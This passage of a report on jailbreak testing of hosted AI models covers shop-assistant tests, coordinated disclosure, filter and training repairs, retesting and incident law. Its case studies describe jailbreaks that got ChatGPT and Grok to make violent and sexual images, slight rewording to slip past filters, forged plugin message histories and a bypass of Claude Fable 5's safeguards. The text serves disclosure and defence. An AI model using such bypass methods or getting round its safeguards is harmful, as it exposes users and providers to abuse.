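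An application can also pass its own tests when its model does badly in a general evaluation. Suppose external testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to write convincing scam emails. The shop's software shows customers only their own orders, sends refunds only to the original card and requires staff approval for anything over $50, and the assistant can't send emails. The assistant could then pass every test of orders and refunds, although a visitor might still get it to write a scam email in the chat window. That counts as a failure only if the shop included such misuse in its list of forbidden outcomes.

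### Does a safe model make a safe application?

The claim that it does rests on four premises:

1. The provider's tests show that the model resists attacks.
2. The application runs the same model under similar conditions.
3. The tests covered the harms that matter to the application developer.
4. Those harms can happen only if the model gives in to an attack.

The first premise can be true for one attack and false for another, as with Claude's results for overridden instructions and falsified information. The second is false if the application removes a protection that the model relies on, as the simulated plugin did when it accepted forged messages.

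The third premise is mostly false for the shop, because providers don't test the shop's refund policy. The fourth is false whenever ordinary code has a fault, as with the mistyped order number.

A more resistant model usually makes the same application safer, and the gap between 10.7% and 89.7% in the compliance study is a good reason to choose the model carefully. But the shop shouldn't rely on the model to follow a rule that code can enforce. Nakash and colleagues told retail assistants to verify customers before sensitive actions, but attackers got them to skip this step in 6.7% of attempts with GPT-4o and 46.7% with an open-weight Qwen model.

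### Limits of these checks

A scan can break the provider's usage terms or trigger its account monitoring. If the shop scans from the account that runs its live assistant, a suspension could cut off real customers. It should ask the provider what testing it allows and leave out attacks on subjects such as weapons, which would reveal little about how its assistant handles refunds. Tests through consumer apps have a similar problem. Steel and colleagues would have needed thousands of new accounts to keep the apps' memory of earlier chats from affecting later ones, and creating them might have violated the platforms' terms.

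The requests are cheap. In the McGill audit, some 26,000 requests cost about $42, or 0.16 cents each, not counting the attacking model, which the researchers ran on a university computer. If the shop runs 40 tests ten times with eight messages each, it sends 3,200 requests, which would cost about $5 at that rate and $50 at ten times the rate. Reading 100 of the conversations at three minutes each takes five hours, so staff time will probably cost more than the model.

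The provider's hidden filters make a good result harder to interpret, and a plugin can hide information too. The eight plugins that accepted forged histories showed no sign of the forged messages in their administrators' dashboards. Before buying a plugin, the shop should check that it can see everything the plugin sends to the model.

A provider can also change the model or its filters without notice, and an overall score may not reveal the change. When Google released a new Gemini Flash model during the McGill audit, the researchers repeated their API tests. The attacks' overall success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but successful attacks about self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and those about bullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The shop should therefore compare results for each forbidden outcome separately.

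If a test's result changes, the shop should also repeat the test before blaming the provider. In 27% of the audit's test conditions, attacks with the same goal succeeded in one run and failed in another. Between full checks, the shop can run a few of its most important tests every night and turn off automatic refunds if one fails repeatedly.

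## How findings are reported, repaired and retested

Only the provider can repair a weakness in a hosted model, so whoever finds one has to report it and wait. An online shop that uses the model can't fix such a weakness itself, but it can fix a fault in its own refund code the day it discovers the fault.

For ordinary software, the routine for reporting and fixing flaws is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, the company confirms the flaw and releases a patch, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed period, usually a few months. If several companies share the flaw, a neutral coordinator can notify them all. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks.

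### The report and the reply

A tester who jailbreaks a hosted model first has to find out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by providers, security agencies and incident databases. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for whether the tester had used the app or the API. Providers said they need these details to repair a flaw.

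A report may also get no useful answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent for fear of lawsuits, because a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. Companies do have that incentive, but one unanswered email could also mean that nobody was reading the mailbox.

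Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the disclosure policies that mention AI give a definite time for responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that don't mention AI. However, a company that responds promptly may still be slow to repair the vulnerability, and many companies have no disclosure policy.

Providers also have to sort the reports they receive. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two models, and many of them may exploit the same weakness. The AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warn in their 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses* that this sorting can take a lot of work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they advise providers to look for weaknesses themselves before inviting reports, define what they want reported, and make each report easy to track and reproduce.

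### What a repair changes

Repairing a model rarely covers untried cases as reliably as adding a missing check to a bank's website, which protects every account, including those nobody has tried to open.

The quickest repair is usually a new filter, trained on examples of the reported attack. The filter scores each new request by how closely it resembles those examples and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. If an attacker changes the request enough to score below the threshold, it reaches the model, which answers as it did before because its weights haven't changed. The provider can block more variants by lowering the threshold, but this also blocks more harmless requests.

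Further training changes the model itself, so it can help against attacks that the filter misses. It takes longer, and because the same weights handle every task, the provider has to check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks. CSET observed some years ago that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or reduce performance.

Removing a feature, as OpenAI does with Lockdown Mode, is more reliable, but a provider can't remove a model's ability to write text.

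A filter update or a round of training may leave the model able to produce the forbidden answer and only make some ways of asking for it less likely to work. A similar jailbreak can therefore still succeed after the original one stops working.

Repairs outside the model can be partial too. *Whisper Leak* (2025), the study of what encrypted chatbot traffic reveals, simulated a defence that mixes decoy packets into the traffic. For GPT-4o mini, the defence lowered the score of an attack based on packet sizes from 98.2% to only 93.8%, where 100% would mean perfect detection of the target topic. For Grok 3 Mini, the score fell from 90.0% to 72.1%.

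### Mindgard and ChatGPT's images

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has been through this cycle of reporting, repair and retesting with OpenAI at least twice. In February 2026 it described a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised images, some with the faces of public figures. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed the prompt slightly and still got objectionable images, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

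In May, Mindgard reported a different jailbreak that made ChatGPT produce violent and sexual images, including pictures of dead women. The BBC covered the finding in June. OpenAI said it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of request, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). Mindgard said it then found other ways around them. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, small changes to the prompts were enough.

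On 22 June, Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale published an account of the work with redacted images. By then, OpenAI had apparently not replied to the May report, although it had answered the BBC. Publicity may have sped up the repair, but OpenAI could also have started work on it in May without telling Mindgard.

OpenAI says in its defence that it combines automated checks with human review rather than relying on a single safeguard. Its documentation describes filters that check the request before ChatGPT makes an image and a model that checks the result before the user sees it. OpenAI says it added safeguards to ChatGPT Images 2.0 because more realistic pictures could make deepfakes more convincing. Its rules forbid sexual violence and intimate images made without consent, but allow some violent or erotic content for educational, historical, artistic or news purposes. A filter that blocked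 every picture of an injury would also block illustrations for a history lesson.

Mindgard sells security testing and gains from the publicity, but OpenAI's decision to add safeguards is good evidence that the original problem was real. The only evidence for the later bypasses is Mindgard's own account. Even if those bypasses worked, the safeguards could have made such images much harder to get.

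The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) describes the tested version, GPT-5.4, as the latest, while InternetUA calls it the second most recent.

In July, Mindgard found that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). OpenAI's new safeguards could not protect Grok's users. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that providers pass reports on to competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members share.

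### Retesting a repair

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a repair that outsiders tested. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone.

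Anthropic said early in the dispute that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. It is hard for a provider to reproduce a flaw from a spoken description. After reviewing the report, Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored the model on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

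Even a 1% success rate would matter to an attacker who keeps trying, though Anthropic says that in the few cases the classifier misses, the answer may not be detailed enough to help. The 99% block rate applies only to the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks variants.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, even though, by Anthropic's account, the route it closes gave attackers almost nothing new. The company considered the original finding minor because every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

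A thorough retest covers more than the original prompt:

- the reported attack, repeated often enough to detect a lower success rate
- reworded versions that the tester did not send to the provider
- other methods of getting the same forbidden result
- harmless requests on the same subject

The reworded versions serve the same purpose as the tests the online shop holds back. Suppose a tester has 20 versions of an attack and sends the provider ten. If the repaired model blocks all ten but only four of the other ten, the new filter has mostly learned to recognise the reported texts. The tester can then send the remaining versions and write new ones for the next retest.

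### How long repairs take

There are no public statistics on how quickly providers repair jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body publish how long fixes take for each model. For now, the best evidence comes from individual cases, including some from earlier sections.

| Finding | Time to repair |
|---|---|
| Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, an ordinary software flaw | About 14 hours |
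| SecureBio's discovery that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused some biology requests | 7 days, before release |
| Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 | At most 18 days after the export controls |
| Mindgard's violent and sexual images from ChatGPT | Between two and a half and seven weeks; Mindgard says variants still worked |
| *Whisper Leak*, for the four companies named as having fixed it | Roughly one to five months |

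*Whisper Leak* was reported to providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had acted by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never responded despite repeated messages. The researchers delayed publication until November to give willing providers time to act. They collected all their results before the repairs, so the paper doesn't show how well the repairs work.

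Flaws in ordinary software often take longer to fix. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release for fixed cases was between 96 and 119 days. Companies seem to use most of the time they are given, so a deadline for jailbreaks might also become the usual repair time.

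The comparison makes providers look better than they are, because most of the model cases were urgent or well publicised, and a provider may count a filter that stops one version of an attack as a repair. Providers do have one real advantage, since a change on their own servers protects every user at once, without anyone installing a patch.

More reports won't necessarily lead to more repairs. By November 2026, a programme called Patch the Planet had reported 2,118 software flaws, of which 506 (24%) had a fix. *SoK* finds that most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed. Providers could face the same problem if automated tools produce jailbreaks faster than their staff can sort them.

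### What to publish

When testers publish a finding, customers and lawmakers learn about the weakness, other researchers can check the work, and a provider that has ignored a private report comes under pressure. Publication can also alert other providers whose models have the same weakness. If testers publish nothing, the public has to rely on the provider's word that the problem was small and that the repair worked.

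The main argument against publishing full details is that attackers can use them immediately. Publication can also make a jailbreak more severe under Anthropic's draft severity scale, which includes a score for how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted tester keeps confidential may get zero.

In ordinary software, waiting for a patch before publishing a vulnerability removes much of the danger, at least for people who install the patch. Waiting helps less with jailbreaks, because a published prompt can show attackers which variants to try and may still work on other companies' models, as Mindgard's did on Grok. There is therefore still a strong case for withholding the exact wording after a repair.

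A tester can show the prompts only to the provider and an independent body, as with a private test suite, and publish the rest of the findings so that customers still learn that the weakness exists.

*ADVERSA* described general types of attack but withheld the exact prompts, which researchers can request. Its author did not notify any provider, reasoning that the methods were widely known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability. This is a weak reason, because a provider may know about a method without knowing that it still works on a particular model, and emailing the prompts would have taken little effort.

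Some programmes restrict even general descriptions of findings. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing their findings, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's equivalent puts all prompts, answers and findings under a confidentiality agreement. These terms keep dangerous material private, but they can also hide how long a repair took and may stop a tester from warning another provider.

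Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement. Testers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want this approach for other subjects. They would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but allow general findings to be published after a repair or a fixed period.

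### Legal risks for testers

Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks providers' usage policies, even if the tester plans to report the result. The provider may also lock the tester's account, as one did with GAO's, and the tester may then be unable to check the repair.

Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow certain rules while testing in good faith. Piao and colleagues found it in only 18% of disclosure policies that don't mention AI, and more than twice as often in those that do. But the promise may not apply to jailbreaks if the policy excludes them, and some rules are too vague to be much use. One policy forbids "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious tester could take to include almost any attack.

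*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith testing, and a shared system for notifying every affected company. *FLARE-AI* puts the standard reports and the shared system into practice. Its form has six required fields, with further questions that depend on the answers. The tester can download the report or send it to several providers, security agencies and databases at once. CERT and MITRE, which maintain widely used security databases and procedures, helped design FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

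Providers reasonably object to unlimited safe harbour because criminals could claim to be researchers. Conditions such as reporting promptly and leaving other users' data alone can reduce this risk. A provider's promise also can't override criminal law. For example, a test of an image generator might produce child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess or even to submit as evidence. *FLARE-AI* therefore asks about such material at the start and directs the tester to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

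### What the law requires

A jailbreak found by a tester would almost certainly not count as a reportable incident in California. SB 53 requires large providers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The law's definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
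- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a provider loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its provider to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. GAO's attack plans would not qualify because they harmed nobody, but a jailbreak could qualify if someone used it in an attack of that size.

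New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Providers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the duty applies as soon as they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. That wording doesn't change how serious an event must be, so a tester's jailbreak probably wouldn't count in New York either. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. A tester could therefore write to the state directly but would have to explain why the finding qualifies.

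Both laws define large companies as those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither law sets a deadline for repairing a jailbreak.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large providers from 2028. An audit could reveal a pattern of ignored reports, even if no single report described an incident as the law defines it, but only if the auditors examine how the provider handles reports.

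The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious incidents involving their most advanced models to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They would not normally have to report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody.

Signatories to the code agree to give independent evaluators access to these models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, over their tests or publications if the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory can normally delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days after learning of it. But these promises apply to evaluators who receive access under the code, so they would probably not protect someone who posed as an ordinary user, as GAO's investigators did.
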